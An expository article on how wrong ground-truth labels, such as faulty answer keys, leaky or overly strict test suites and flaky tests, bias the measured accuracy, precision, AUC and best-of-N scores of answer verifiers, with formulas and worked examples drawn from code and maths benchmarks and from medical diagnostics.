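# How wrong ground-truth labels distort the scoring of answer verifiers

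## What a verifier is scored against, and how that can be wrong

An answer verifier is a model or program that judges whether a proposed answer to a problem is correct. The problem may be a school maths question, a programming contest task or a bug in real software, and the proposed answer usually comes from a language model. Some verifiers accept or reject the answer, while others give it a score.

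A language model that attempts the same problem a hundred times will often produce both right and wrong answers, and a verifier judges which of these attempts, called candidates, are right. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N candidates and returns the one the verifier scores highest. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used this method to raise accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 73% to 93.4%. Verifiers are also used in training, where the verdict on each candidate becomes the reward and the model learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts.

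Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with labels. A label records whether a candidate is "correct" or "incorrect", and it comes from an answer key, a test suite or a human annotator, any of which can be mistaken. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of fact-checking for long research reports, points out that scoring a verifier by its agreement with human labels treats those labels as a stand-in for true labels that nobody observes. When a human label is wrong, a verifier loses a point for the right verdict and gains one for repeating the mistake.

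### Building the test set

Researchers usually start from an existing benchmark. They sample candidate answers for each problem, label them, run the verifier on the same candidates and count how often its verdicts match the labels. The labeling method varies.

For questions with a short final answer, the label comes from comparing that answer with the reference answer stored with the problem. The rule or model that makes the comparison is called the grader. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used people instead. They sampled one answer from each of 22 models to 8,000 reasoning questions with reference answers, which gave 176,000 candidates. A language model provisionally labelled the candidates, and the team kept two labelled correct and two labelled incorrect per question. At least two annotators then labelled these independently, and a third settled disagreements. The final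 set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect candidate. Even with these checks, the label records agreement with the reference answer, so a second annotator offers little protection if the reference answer is wrong.

For programs, the label usually comes from hidden tests, input-output checks that the program's author cannot see. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used such tests to turn two sets of short Python exercises into benchmarks for verifiers. They prompted GPT-4o for both correct and deliberately faulty solutions, then ranked the programs by the share of the benchmark's tests each one passed. A verifier does well if it reproduces this ranking. One of the exercise sets, HumanEval, averages 9.6 tests per problem in its original form and 764.1 in an extended form, so the same program can get quite different labels in the two versions.

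For software repair, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from open-source projects. The candidates were the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one of its added lines removed, and the benchmark's own tests supplied the labels. The team also checked the labels on several benchmarks. Among other things, it checked whether the official tests accept the reference solution and whether three repeated runs agree, and a person reviewed any verdict that contradicted the candidate's intended label.

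A test suite is thus also a kind of verifier. *AetherCode* (2025), a programming contest benchmark, treats each problem's test suite as a binary classifier and measures how many correct programs the suite passes and how many wrong ones it rejects. The error rates defined below therefore apply both to the verifier under study and to whatever produced the labels it is scored against.

### The scores

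Six measures recur in this literature.

- Accuracy is the share of candidates on which the verdict matches the label.
- The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. One minus this is the true negative rate.
- Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.
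- Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems on which the verifier's top-scored candidate out of N is correct.

Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of candidates. In the harder version of the test set by Yan and colleagues, 709 of 1,000 candidates are wrong, so a verifier that rejects everything would score 70.9%. The best models scored between 72% and 73%. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checking programs for AI agents, avoids this problem by averaging the true positive and true negative rates over tasks and rescaling the result so that a verifier that gives every candidate the same verdict scores zero.

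Precision matters most for a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out that with unlimited resampling, the system's accuracy converges to the verifier's precision. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same limit for a system that draws more and more candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random.

In practice "correct" in all six definitions means "labelled correct".

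### Where wrong labels come from

A false positive label marks a wrong candidate as correct, and a false negative label marks a correct one as incorrect. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors in model training, where "verifier" often means the answer key and grader together. They trace the errors to wrong or incomplete references, the step that extracts and compares the answer, and the checker or tests themselves.

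The simplest case is a wrong answer key. Suppose a problem asks what 12 pens cost at three for $2, and the key lists $6 instead of $8. Candidates that answer $8 get false negative labels, and a candidate that answers $6 gets a false positive one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K and the exam collection MMLU-Pro had carried over into later benchmarks, sometimes into many generated variants of the same item.

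An ambiguous problem can cause similar errors even when the key is not exactly wrong. "How many days are there between Monday and Friday?" has three defensible answers, 3, 4 or 5, depending on which end days count. If the key lists only 4, answers of 3 and 5 get false negative labels.

The grader can also be wrong. If the key is x² + x and a candidate writes x(x + 1), a grader that compares strings will reject the correct answer. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts only "4" when the right answer is "$4.00". Its reviewers found that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were faulty as graded on HELM, a public leaderboard, and that grading issues accounted for 93.3% of those.

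Graders vary widely in how many correct answers they reject. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning and ran four widely used graders on them. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one grader's failures, and a trailing full stop could be enough; difficult algebra was not the main cause. One of the four also accepted wrong answers. It used a relative numerical tolerance of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer once the true value reached 10,000. Real candidate answers do not contain these rewrites at the rates Xin generated them, so the percentages measure how far graders disagree, not how many labels in a given test set are wrong.

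Tests for programs can also produce wrong labels, because weak tests let broken programs pass. For example, a program that should return the largest number in a list, but starts its running maximum at zero, gives the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers. If no test contains such a list, the program gets a false positive label.

Tests can also be too strict. Suppose the task is to return any two numbers in a list that add up to ten. Given 1, 9, 4 and 6, a program returns 4 and 6, but the test accepts only 1 and 9. A test input may also be invalid. For example, the problem statement says the list will not be empty, but one test supplies an empty list, and a correct averaging program crashes when it divides by zero. In both cases, a correct program gets a false negative label.

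These two faults are common in CodeContests, a widely used collection of contest problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, ran each problem's tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of those solutions failed. Part of the reason is how the tests were generated. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a script mutated existing inputs, for example by incrementing integers, and kept a mutated input if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it. But 30 programs can give the same output on an input that the problem statement forbids.

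Some tests give different results on repeated runs. A correct program that takes about a second may pass a one-second limit on an idle machine and fail it on a busy one. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of repair tasks, *Large Language Monkeys* found that the test suites for 11.3% of problems gave inconsistent results on the same candidate, and some of these suites occasionally failed the reference solution. In two problems, the results varied partly because the candidate returned the items of a Python set, which have no fixed order, and passed only when they happened to come out in the right order.

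The last source is a right final answer reached by wrong reasoning. Asked for the area of a square with side 4, a candidate adds up the four sides and gets 16. The grader sees 16 and labels the answer correct. That label is a false positive if it is meant to cover the reasoning, but it is fine if only the final answer counts. Gupta and Joshi describe what the label should cover as the designer's choice.

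The choice matters more on hard problems. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, had annotators check model responses to science and engineering problems, and 16.98% reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. On GSM8K, by contrast, *Large Language Monkeys* reports that more than 90% of 105 solutions that matched the answer key used sound steps. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted flawed derivations that reach the right answer into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a solver cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets the correct value, 1/4. Another is the "miracle step" of the title, where the correct result suddenly appears after a derivation that does not lead to it.

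### Errors in a problem and errors in a candidate

A wrong key is an error in the problem, so it affects many labels at once. In the pens example, suppose a fairly good model produces 100 candidates, of which 90 give the true answer of $8, four give the key's answer of $6 and six give something else. The wrong key mislabels the 90 and the four, so 94 of the 100 labels are wrong. A better model would increase that number, because more of its candidates would give the true answer. Sampling more candidates for the same problem does not reduce the proportion of wrong labels.

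*Large Language Monkeys* reports a GSM8K problem with a wrong answer key, found during a manual check of solutions. It was the only problem in the paper's sample for which none of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 10,000 attempts matched the key. All 10,000 were therefore labelled incorrect, including any that were right.

A labelling error can also affect a single candidate, when the tests miss a bug particular to one program but the labels of the other candidates for that problem are correct. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,375 programs that the tests of the contest site AtCoder had accepted and confirmed that 589 were buggy. These came from 74 of the 106 problems, with about eight per affected problem out of as many as 200 examined. Hardly any were copies of one another.

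The two are not perfectly distinct. A gap in the tests belongs to the problem, so every program with the matching bug will pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that test-suite errors, unlike random noise, are persistent and specific to a task, and that the wrong programs that pass look like honest attempts. Xie and colleagues also found problem-level errors in their own setup. They had to withdraw 125 preliminary bug reports because the expected output was wrong, and 123 of them came from a single problem.

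### Two rates that share a name

The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that the tests accept, and the false discovery proportion is the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. Both have the same numerator, the number of wrong candidates accepted, but their denominators can be very different in size.

Consider 10,000 candidates of which 1% are correct, so 100 correct and 9,900 wrong. The tests pass every correct candidate and 2% of the wrong ones. That makes 100 correct and 198 wrong candidates among 298 that pass. The false positive rate is 2%, and yet 198 of 298, about 66%, of the passing candidates are wrong. In general, if a share p of candidates is correct and the tests have true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the false discovery proportion is

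f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp].

With the same tests, the false discovery proportion would be 2% if half the candidates were correct and 95% if one in a thousand were. It depends on both the tests and the source of the candidates, so a figure from one model's samples does not carry over to another's.

Published papers call both quantities "false positive rate", sometimes for the same dataset. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports a false positive rate of 4% for CodeContests, which is a false discovery proportion. The team picked 50 problems that a model had solved, read one passing program for each, and found two of the programs to be wrong. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, report a false positive rate of 7.7% for the CodeContests tests, meaning the share of officially incorrect human submissions that the tests accept. The two numbers measure different things,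 so they do not conflict and neither is an update of the other.

The second paper also reports that the tests reject 46.3% of officially correct submissions. Half the submissions in its sample were correct, so the formula gives about 13% as the share of passing programs that were wrong. If only 1% of submissions had been correct, with the same two error rates, that share would have been about 93%. The 2.9% calculated from the 589 buggy AtCoder programs is also a false discovery proportion, because it is a share of accepted programs.

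Readers often have to work out the denominator of a reported rate themselves. Mang and colleagues list an "FP Rate" of 4/29 for GPT-5 and 12/25 for o4-mini on a set of 32 questions. The denominators appear to be the number of questions each model answered correctly. If so, these rates are also false discovery proportions, with a correct answer counted as wrong when the reasoning behind it is unsound.

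False negative figures can be confused in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses turned out to be correct. The share of correct responses that the checker rejected could be much higher or lower than that.

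## How wrong labels change a verifier's measured score

Suppose that one program in ten is correct, and that a test suite passes every correct program but also 5% of the wrong ones. When researchers score a verifier on this suite's labels, one that really accepts 95% of correct programs may appear to accept only 67% of them, or it may appear to accept 97%, depending on whether the verifier and the tests make their mistakes on the same programs.

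Five quantities are enough to calculate how wrong labels change a verifier's measured score. The share of candidates that are correct is p. The verifier's true positive rate is s, and its false positive rate is f. The chance that a wrong candidate is labeled "correct" is a, and the chance that a correct candidate is labeled "incorrect" is b. If the labels come from a test suite, a is the suite's false positive rate and b is the share of correct programs it rejects.

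*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) distinguishes "original accuracy", which compares a model's outputs with the existing labels, from "corrected accuracy", which uses labels that people have fixed. Researchers nearly always see only original accuracy, though they would rather base decisions on corrected accuracy. The corrected set excludes items with no clear answer, so it would leave out the question about the days between Monday and Friday. The formulas below assume that every candidate is either right or wrong.

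### When label errors and verifier errors are unrelated

In the simplest case, called conditional independence, knowing a candidate's label doesn't help predict the verifier's verdict once we know whether the candidate is correct. The verifier then accepts wrong programs that pass the tests at the same rate as wrong programs that fail them.

A candidate can get the label "correct" in two ways. It can be correct and escape a false negative label, which happens to a share p(1 − b) of all candidates, or it can be wrong and get a false positive label, which happens to a share (1 − p)a. The verifier accepts a fraction s of the correct ones and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so

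measured true positive rate = [p(1 − b)s + (1 − p)af] / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

The same reasoning for candidates labelled incorrect gives

measured false positive rate = [pbs + (1 − p)(1 − a)f] / [pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

These equations come from medical statistics, where researchers often have to compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives them to solve for the true rates and shows that they agree with earlier work by Gart and Buck, who called the measured rates "co-positivity" and "co-negativity". The names fit because the rates measure how often two imperfect procedures agree. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, make the same point about language models that judge answers and are scored against imperfect human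 labels. Their experiments nonetheless treat the MMLU-Pro answer key as exact, although it has known errors.

For example, let p = 0.10, a = 0.05 and b = 0, and suppose verifier X has s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. The counts for 20,000 candidates are as follows.

| Candidates | Number | Label | Accepted by X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | correct | 1,900 |
| Wrong, but pass the tests | 900 | correct | 45 |
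| Wrong, and fail the tests | 17,100 | incorrect | 855 |

X accepts 1,945 of the 2,900 candidates labelled correct, so its measured true positive rate is 67.1%, while the actual rate is 95%. It accepts 855 of the 17,100 candidates labelled incorrect, so its measured false positive rate is 5%, which matches the actual rate. Its verdict matches the label on 18,190 of the 20,000 candidates, so its measured accuracy is 90.95% instead of 95%.

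The true positive rate falls this far because correct candidates are scarce. Only 5% of wrong candidates get a false positive label, but there are nine wrong candidates for every correct one, so 900 of the 2,900 candidates labelled correct are wrong. X rightly rejects 855 of those 900, but each rejection is scored as a miss. The false positive rate does not change because, with b = 0, every candidate labelled incorrect is wrong.

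The true rates s and f do not depend on p, the fraction of candidates that are correct, but the measured rates do. With the same verifier and the same tests, the measured true positive rate is 91% if half the candidates are correct, 67% if a tenth are, and 20% if one in a hundred is. If a team moves to harder problems or samples from a weaker model, its verifier's measured true positive rate can therefore fall sharply even though the verifier is no worse.

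Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this effect for radiology, where language models now read doctors' reports to produce the labels for testing diagnostic models. When 10% of 10,000 patients had the disease and the labels marked 10% of healthy patients as ill, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to catch only about 53% of cases. (The paper's abstract attaches this figure to a 5% labelling error, for which the formula gives 69%.) Repeating the experiment does not remove the error, because it is a bias. For a model whose true sensitivity was 95%, all 5,000 random trials underestimated it once the labels marked more than about 5% of healthy patients as ill.

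False negative labels mostly distort the measured false positive rate, especially when correct candidates are common. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of its answers right, and a strict grader rejects 5% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one. X's measured true positive rate is then correct, but its measured false positive rate is 33% instead of 5%, because nearly a third of the candidates labelled incorrect are actually correct and X accepts most of them. As models improve, this case becomes the more relevant one for many maths benchmarks.

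Bacterial culture, a reference test in medicine, misses many campylobacter infections but hardly ever reports one that is not there. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* analyzed 623 patient samples and found that using culture as the reference understated both the sensitivity and the specificity of every test compared with it.

A verifier that is more accurate than its labels can get an especially low measured score. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity and compared it with a reference that had 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. At their 30% prevalence, the formula gives the test a measured sensitivity of about 53%. In their simulations, the uncorrected sensitivity was more than ten percentage points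 too low even when the reference was more accurate than the test.

Measured precision, by contrast, can go up. If P is the true precision, the measured value is (1 − b)P + a(1 − P), so false positive labels raise it. X accepts 2,800 candidates, of which 1,900 are correct, so its true precision is 67.9%, but its measured precision is 69.5%. The same leaky tests therefore make X look much worse at finding correct programs and slightly more reliable when it accepts one.

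### Comparing verifiers on noisy labels

An absolute score that is too low may not matter much if a researcher only wants to know which of two verifiers is better. Under conditional independence, AUC is a good measure for this purpose. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that label errors pull AUC towards one half by a constant factor. Let α be the share of candidates labelled correct that are in fact wrong, and β the share of candidates labelled incorrect that are in fact correct. Then

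measured AUC − ½ = (1 − α − β)(true AUC − ½).

The example, where α = 900/2,900, or about 0.31, and β = 0, shows why. In 69% of the pairs that AUC compares, the candidate labelled correct is correct, and the verifier ranks the pair as well as it would with clean labels. In the other 31%, both candidates are wrong. Under independence, the verifier ranks the one labelled correct higher in half of these pairs. A true AUC of 0.95 therefore becomes 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.81. X's measured AUC is also 0.81 if we treat its verdicts as scores of 1 and 0. A perfect verifier gets 0.845, and one that ranks at random still gets 0.5.

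The factor is the same for every verifier scored on the same candidates and labels. If α + β is below one, the verifier with the higher true AUC also gets the higher measured AUC. The differences between verifiers shrink, which makes them harder to detect. For example, true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 become 0.81 and 0.776. Measured AUCs from different benchmarks can't be reliably compared, since X would get 0.95 on a clean benchmark and 0.81 on this one.

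The gap between the true and false positive rates shrinks by the same factor. For X, it falls from 90 points to 62. Menon and colleagues state this result for balanced error, the average of the error rates on correct and wrong items, and credit a 1998 paper with proving a special case. They also argue that balanced error and AUC are essentially the only measures one can optimise on noisy labels without knowing the labels' error rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits their 2015 paper with showing that each measure has the same optimum on noisy and clean labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the AUC result to label noise that varies from item to item.

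Research on training uses a similar but different factor. Gupta and Joshi describe how random errors in a reward multiply the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers by 1 − a − b. In the example, this factor is 0.95, a loss of 5%. The same labels cause a 31% loss in scoring, because α also depends on how rare correct candidates are. Labels that are good enough for training may therefore be much less suitable for evaluating a verifier.

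Accuracy gives a weaker guarantee than AUC. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a perfect classifier still gets the highest measured accuracy if label noise depends only on the true class and the right label is the most likely one in each class. In the example, a perfect verifier's measured accuracy is 95.5%. But label noise can reverse the order of two imperfect verifiers. A strict verifier that accepts only 51% of correct candidates and no wrong ones has a true accuracy of 95.1%, slightly above X's 95%, but a measured accuracy of 90.6%, slightly below X's 90.95%. Much of the difference comes from the 45 wrong programs that both X and the tests accept, because measured accuracy credits X for accepting them and counts the strict verifier's rejections as errors.

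### When a verifier shares the labels' mistakes

Those 45 programs are only the overlap that chance produces. A real verifier's errors may overlap with the tests' errors much more. Suppose verifier Y has the same true rates as X. It accepts 1,900 of the 2,000 correct programs and 900 of the 18,000 wrong ones, but those 900 are exactly the wrong programs that the tests pass.

Y then accepts 2,800 of the 2,900 candidates labelled correct and none of those labelled incorrect, so its measured true positive rate is 96.6% and its measured false positive rate is zero. Its measured accuracy is 99.5%, since it disagrees with the labels only on the 100 correct programs it rejects. X and Y have the same true performance.

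The table compares X and Y with three other verifiers. W and Z also have a true positive rate of 95%, a false positive rate of 5%, a precision of 67.9% and an accuracy of 95%. They differ from X and Y only in how many of the 900 mislabelled programs they accept.

| Verifier | Mislabelled programs accepted | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate | Measured precision | Measured accuracy |
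|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 65.5% | 5.3% | 67.9% | 90.5% |
| X | 45 | 67.1% | 5.0% | 69.5% | 90.95% |
| W | 450 | 81.0% | 2.6% | 83.9% | 95.0% |
| Y | 900 | 96.6% | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 0 | 69.0% | 0% | 100% | 95.5% |

The perfect verifier correctly judges all 900 answers that the tests mislabeled, but each is scored as an error, so its measured accuracy is four percentage points lower than Y's. Tuning a verifier to score well on these labels would train it to make the same mistakes as the tests.

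Such overlap can arise naturally. For example, a verifier that generates its own test inputs from the positive integers will accept the program that starts its running maximum at zero, just as weak hidden tests do. A wrong answer key can also create overlap if it came from a mistake that language models tend to make too.

The tests and the verifier can make the same errors even if they use different methods, because some bugs are hard to find. Suppose 1,800 of the wrong programs have subtle bugs, and the tests and the verifier each miss a random half of these while catching every other wrong program. Each still has an overall false positive rate of 5%, but about 450 programs are missed by both. Verifier W in the table shows this case. Its measured accuracy happens to be right, but its measured true positive rate is 14 points too low.

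Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume independence when the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. But Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, says that independence often cannot be assumed, especially when both rely on the same phenomenon or process. This is a concern when one language model produces the labels and another is the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent evidence.

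People share mistakes too. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, had three labels for each of 80,476 emails: a carefully produced one and two from web users. Each set of user labels disagreed with the careful labels on about 5,500 emails. If those errors had been independent within spam and within legitimate mail, both user labels would have been wrong on about 460 emails. In their tables, both disagreed with the careful label on 1,467. Some of these may be errors in the careful labels, which Cormack and Kołcz guess are wrong about 0.5% of the time, or on roughly 400 emails. Even after subtracting all 400, the overlap would be more than twice what independence predicts.

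*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example of how moderate dependence between two tests can inflate measured sensitivity. The reference test detects half of infections and gives no false positives, while the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If their errors are independent, the new test's measured sensitivity is also 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it rises to 96%, because the new test tends to detect the same infections as the reference. Measured specificity rises only from 82.2% to 84.0%.

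In a more extreme case, Foody simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and scored it against a reference with 30% errors that overlapped with the classifier's own. The classifier got a relatively high Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular summary of binary classification. Overlapping errors can inflate accuracy in the same way. If the classifier is wrong on half the cases and all the reference's errors fall among them, its measured accuracy is 80% rather than 50%. Foody concludes that independent errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. A researcher who does not know how the errors overlap therefore cannot tell whether a score is too high or too low.

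### Limits that hold without any assumption

Even when the overlap is unknown, measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy by at most e, the share of all candidates with a wrong label. This is because each wrong label can change only whether the verifier agrees with the label for that one candidate. In the example, 900 of 20,000 labels are wrong, so e is 4.5%. If a verifier's true accuracy is 95%, its measured accuracy must be between 90.5% and 99.5%, and Z and Y are at those two limits.

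The limits are tighter for a very good verifier. If r is its true error rate, its measured error rate is at least the difference between r and the label error rate e, and at most their sum. Cormack and Kołcz give an example with labels that are wrong 6% of the time. A spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will have a measured error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, and one with a true error rate of 1% will have a measured error rate between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter can get the better score. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, had earlier derived upper and lower bounds for the true error rate when the labeller and the classifier are not independent.

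If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a verifier that never repeats a labelling error disagrees with all of those labels, so its measured accuracy can be at most 1 − e. With 4.5% of labels wrong, any score above 95.5% shows that the verifier has repeated some of the errors. Y disagrees with the labels on only 0.5% of candidates, so it must agree with a wrong label, and therefore be wrong itself, on at least 4%. This check requires an estimate of e, but not knowledge of which labels are wrong.

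Wrong labels can distort the measured gap between two verifiers by up to 2e, twice the limit for a single verifier's score. When the verifiers disagree on a wrongly labelled candidate, the correct verdict is scored as wrong and the incorrect one as right. In the table, Y beats Z by nine points, although the true gap is zero. Without some assumption about how the errors fall, wrong labels on 0.5% of candidates could account for a one-point lead, which is larger than the gap between the best models on the harder test set of Yan and colleagues.

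In practice the distortion is often smaller. When two verifiers give the same verdict, a wrong label affects both scores equally, so only wrong labels on candidates where they disagree change the gap between them. Similar verifiers may disagree on few candidates. Cormack and Kołcz compared 17 spam filters in pairs, looking only at the emails on which each pair disagreed. They ranked the filters once with the careful labels and once with the web users' labels, which were wrong about 6.7% of the time. The two rankings differed only by two swaps between neighbours. So noisy labels can leave a ranking mostly intact, at least when the labellers and the systems under test work in very different ways.

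The limit of e also applies only to accuracy. The true positive rate has a smaller denominator, so the same wrong labels can change it more. In the table, when 4.5% of labels are wrong, the measured true positive rate can be anywhere from 65.5% to 96.6%.

### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, the score depends only on the label of the candidate the verifier selects, so a wrong answer key can turn a right selection into a failure. In the pens example, where the true answer is $8 but the key lists $6, a perfect verifier selects an $8 candidate and fails the problem, while a verifier that selects one of the few $6 candidates passes. If 5% of a benchmark's problems have wrong keys, a verifier that always selects a right answer will score 95%.

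Researchers usually compare a best-of-N score with a ceiling, the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is marked correct. A perfect verifier would reach that ceiling if the labels were right. In the pens example, 4% of candidates give the key's answer, so a sample of 100 will include at least one about 98% of the time. The problem then counts as solvable in the ceiling, and when the perfect verifier is marked wrong on it, the gap looks like a verification error.

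False positive labels raise the ceiling more generally. If tests pass 5% of wrong programs at random, then for a problem the model never solves, 40% of samples of ten programs and 99% of samples of a hundred will contain at least one that passes. Drawing more candidates therefore raises the apparent ceiling even if the model cannot solve any of the remaining problems.

The running example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose each problem gets ten candidates, each with a 10% chance of being correct, and the tests and verifiers make errors at the same rates as before. The system picks one at random from the candidates the verifier accepts, or from all ten if it accepts none.

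| | True best-of-10 accuracy | Measured best-of-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| X | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Y | 53.0% | 78.0% |
| Perfect verifier | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| Ceiling | 65.1% | 79.1% |

Y appears to be almost at the ceiling, and the perfect verifier appears to be 12 points below it. Those 12 points come from problems where no candidate is correct but at least one wrong candidate passes the tests, so a verifier can gain them only by selecting wrong programs that pass.

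Y's score is off by 25 points even though only 4.5% of all labels are wrong, because Y tends to select candidates with false positive labels. A best-of-N score can be off by as much as the share of selected candidates with wrong labels, which can be far larger than e.

The apparent ceiling at large N also depends on how the errors are spread over problems, so two benchmarks with the same average error rate can have quite different apparent ceilings. Suppose the tests for one problem in ten pass half of all wrong programs, and the tests for the other problems pass none. The average is still 5%, but false positives can now raise the ceiling on only a tenth of the problems, however many candidates the system draws.

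Some evidence suggests that ceilings are inflated on real benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that with HumanEval's extended tests, the share of problems with at least one passing program among k samples fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. Wrong programs probably don't account for the whole drop, since stricter tests can introduce errors of their own. On MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that extended tests rejected, but inspection found that only about half of such programs were wrong.

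False negative labels also distort the measured false positive rate of verifiers that produce scores, especially when the true rate is close to zero. That range matters when N is large, because the winner then comes from the very top of the verifier's ranking. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a system can reach depends on the verifier's true positive rate when its false positive rate is close to zero. Suppose there are 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong candidates, and 20 of the correct ones are labelled incorrect. If the threshold is strict enough that the verifier accepts 500 correct candidates and no wrong ones, about ten of those 500 will be labelled incorrect, so the measured false positive rate will be about 1% instead of zero. A stricter threshold will not remove these errors, because the mislabelled candidates are correct and a good verifier gives them high scores.

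## Competitive programming: wrong programs that pass the hidden tests

The formulas above need error rates for the labels, and several teams have measured these rates for competitive programming. In a programming contest, an automatic judge runs each submitted program on hidden tests and accepts it if every output is right and the program stays within time and memory limits. Sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder have stored millions of submissions with their verdicts, but researchers often cannot get the full tests. They therefore usually need replacement tests to label a language model's programs, and they can use the old submissions to check how good those tests are.

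### Reading passing programs by hand

Four early checks relied on people instead. DeepMind built the CodeContests dataset to train and evaluate AlphaCode, its 2022 system for writing contest programs. The 4% figure described earlier, from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, comes from one of these checks. Each check covered 50 passing programs, one per problem, from a model with a billion parameters. APPS, in the first row, is an older collection of programming problems.

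| Test set | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% (46–72%) | 70% (56–81%) |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% (19–44%) | not applicable |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 62% (48–74%) | 88% (76–94%) |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 4% (1–13%) | 46% (33–60%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson confidence intervals for 50 cases. They are wide, and for the 4% in the last row, the true share could be as high as one in eight. But chance can't explain the drop from 62% to 4%. The intervals don't account for readers' mistakes. Readers are more likely to miss a subtle bug than to report one that doesn't exist, so the true shares are more likely to be above these figures than below them.

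These figures are all false discovery proportions, so they depend on how the model produced the programs. The team drew up to 200 samples per problem for HumanEval, 10,000 for APPS and a million for CodeContests. CodeContests had the lowest figure even though it had the most samples and harder problems, both of which tend to raise the figure by bringing in problems on which correct programs are rare.

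The raw tests were weak partly because Codeforces does not fully display tests longer than about 400 characters. The team added tests by making small random changes to existing inputs, stopping at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem. The team also dropped problems from the evaluation sets if they had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if all those tests had the same expected output, because a program that always prints that output could pass them. The 4% reflects both the added tests and the dropped problems, and the paper does not separate their effects.

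Neither step did enough about slow programs. In the last row, 21 of the 50 passing programs gave the right outputs but were too slow for the contest's limits. A program that compares every pair of items in a list finishes at once on 20 items but needs about 20 billion comparisons on 200,000. A small change to a short input usually gives another short input, so the generated tests would rarely expose such a program.

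If the time limit is part of the problem, 46% of these "correct" labels were wrong. A verifier that reads the code and rejects it for its slow algorithm would lose a point each time. A benchmark can reasonably ignore speed, but then the verifier's instructions have to say that speed doesn't count.

### Correct programs that the tests reject

The AlphaCode team read only programs that had passed, so its table does not cover correct programs that fail. As mentioned earlier, *Large Language Monkeys* reports that the tests for 35 of 122 problems (29%) reject some solutions that CodeContests lists as correct. Some tests accept only one of several correct outputs, and others break the problem's own rules.

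The 29% is the share of problems where at least one listed solution failed, not the share of correct programs that the tests reject. These problems still affect best-of-N results, because a candidate has to be correct and also happen to produce the output that the tests expect, which the paper compares to rolling dice. A verifier cannot predict which of two correct candidates will produce that output.

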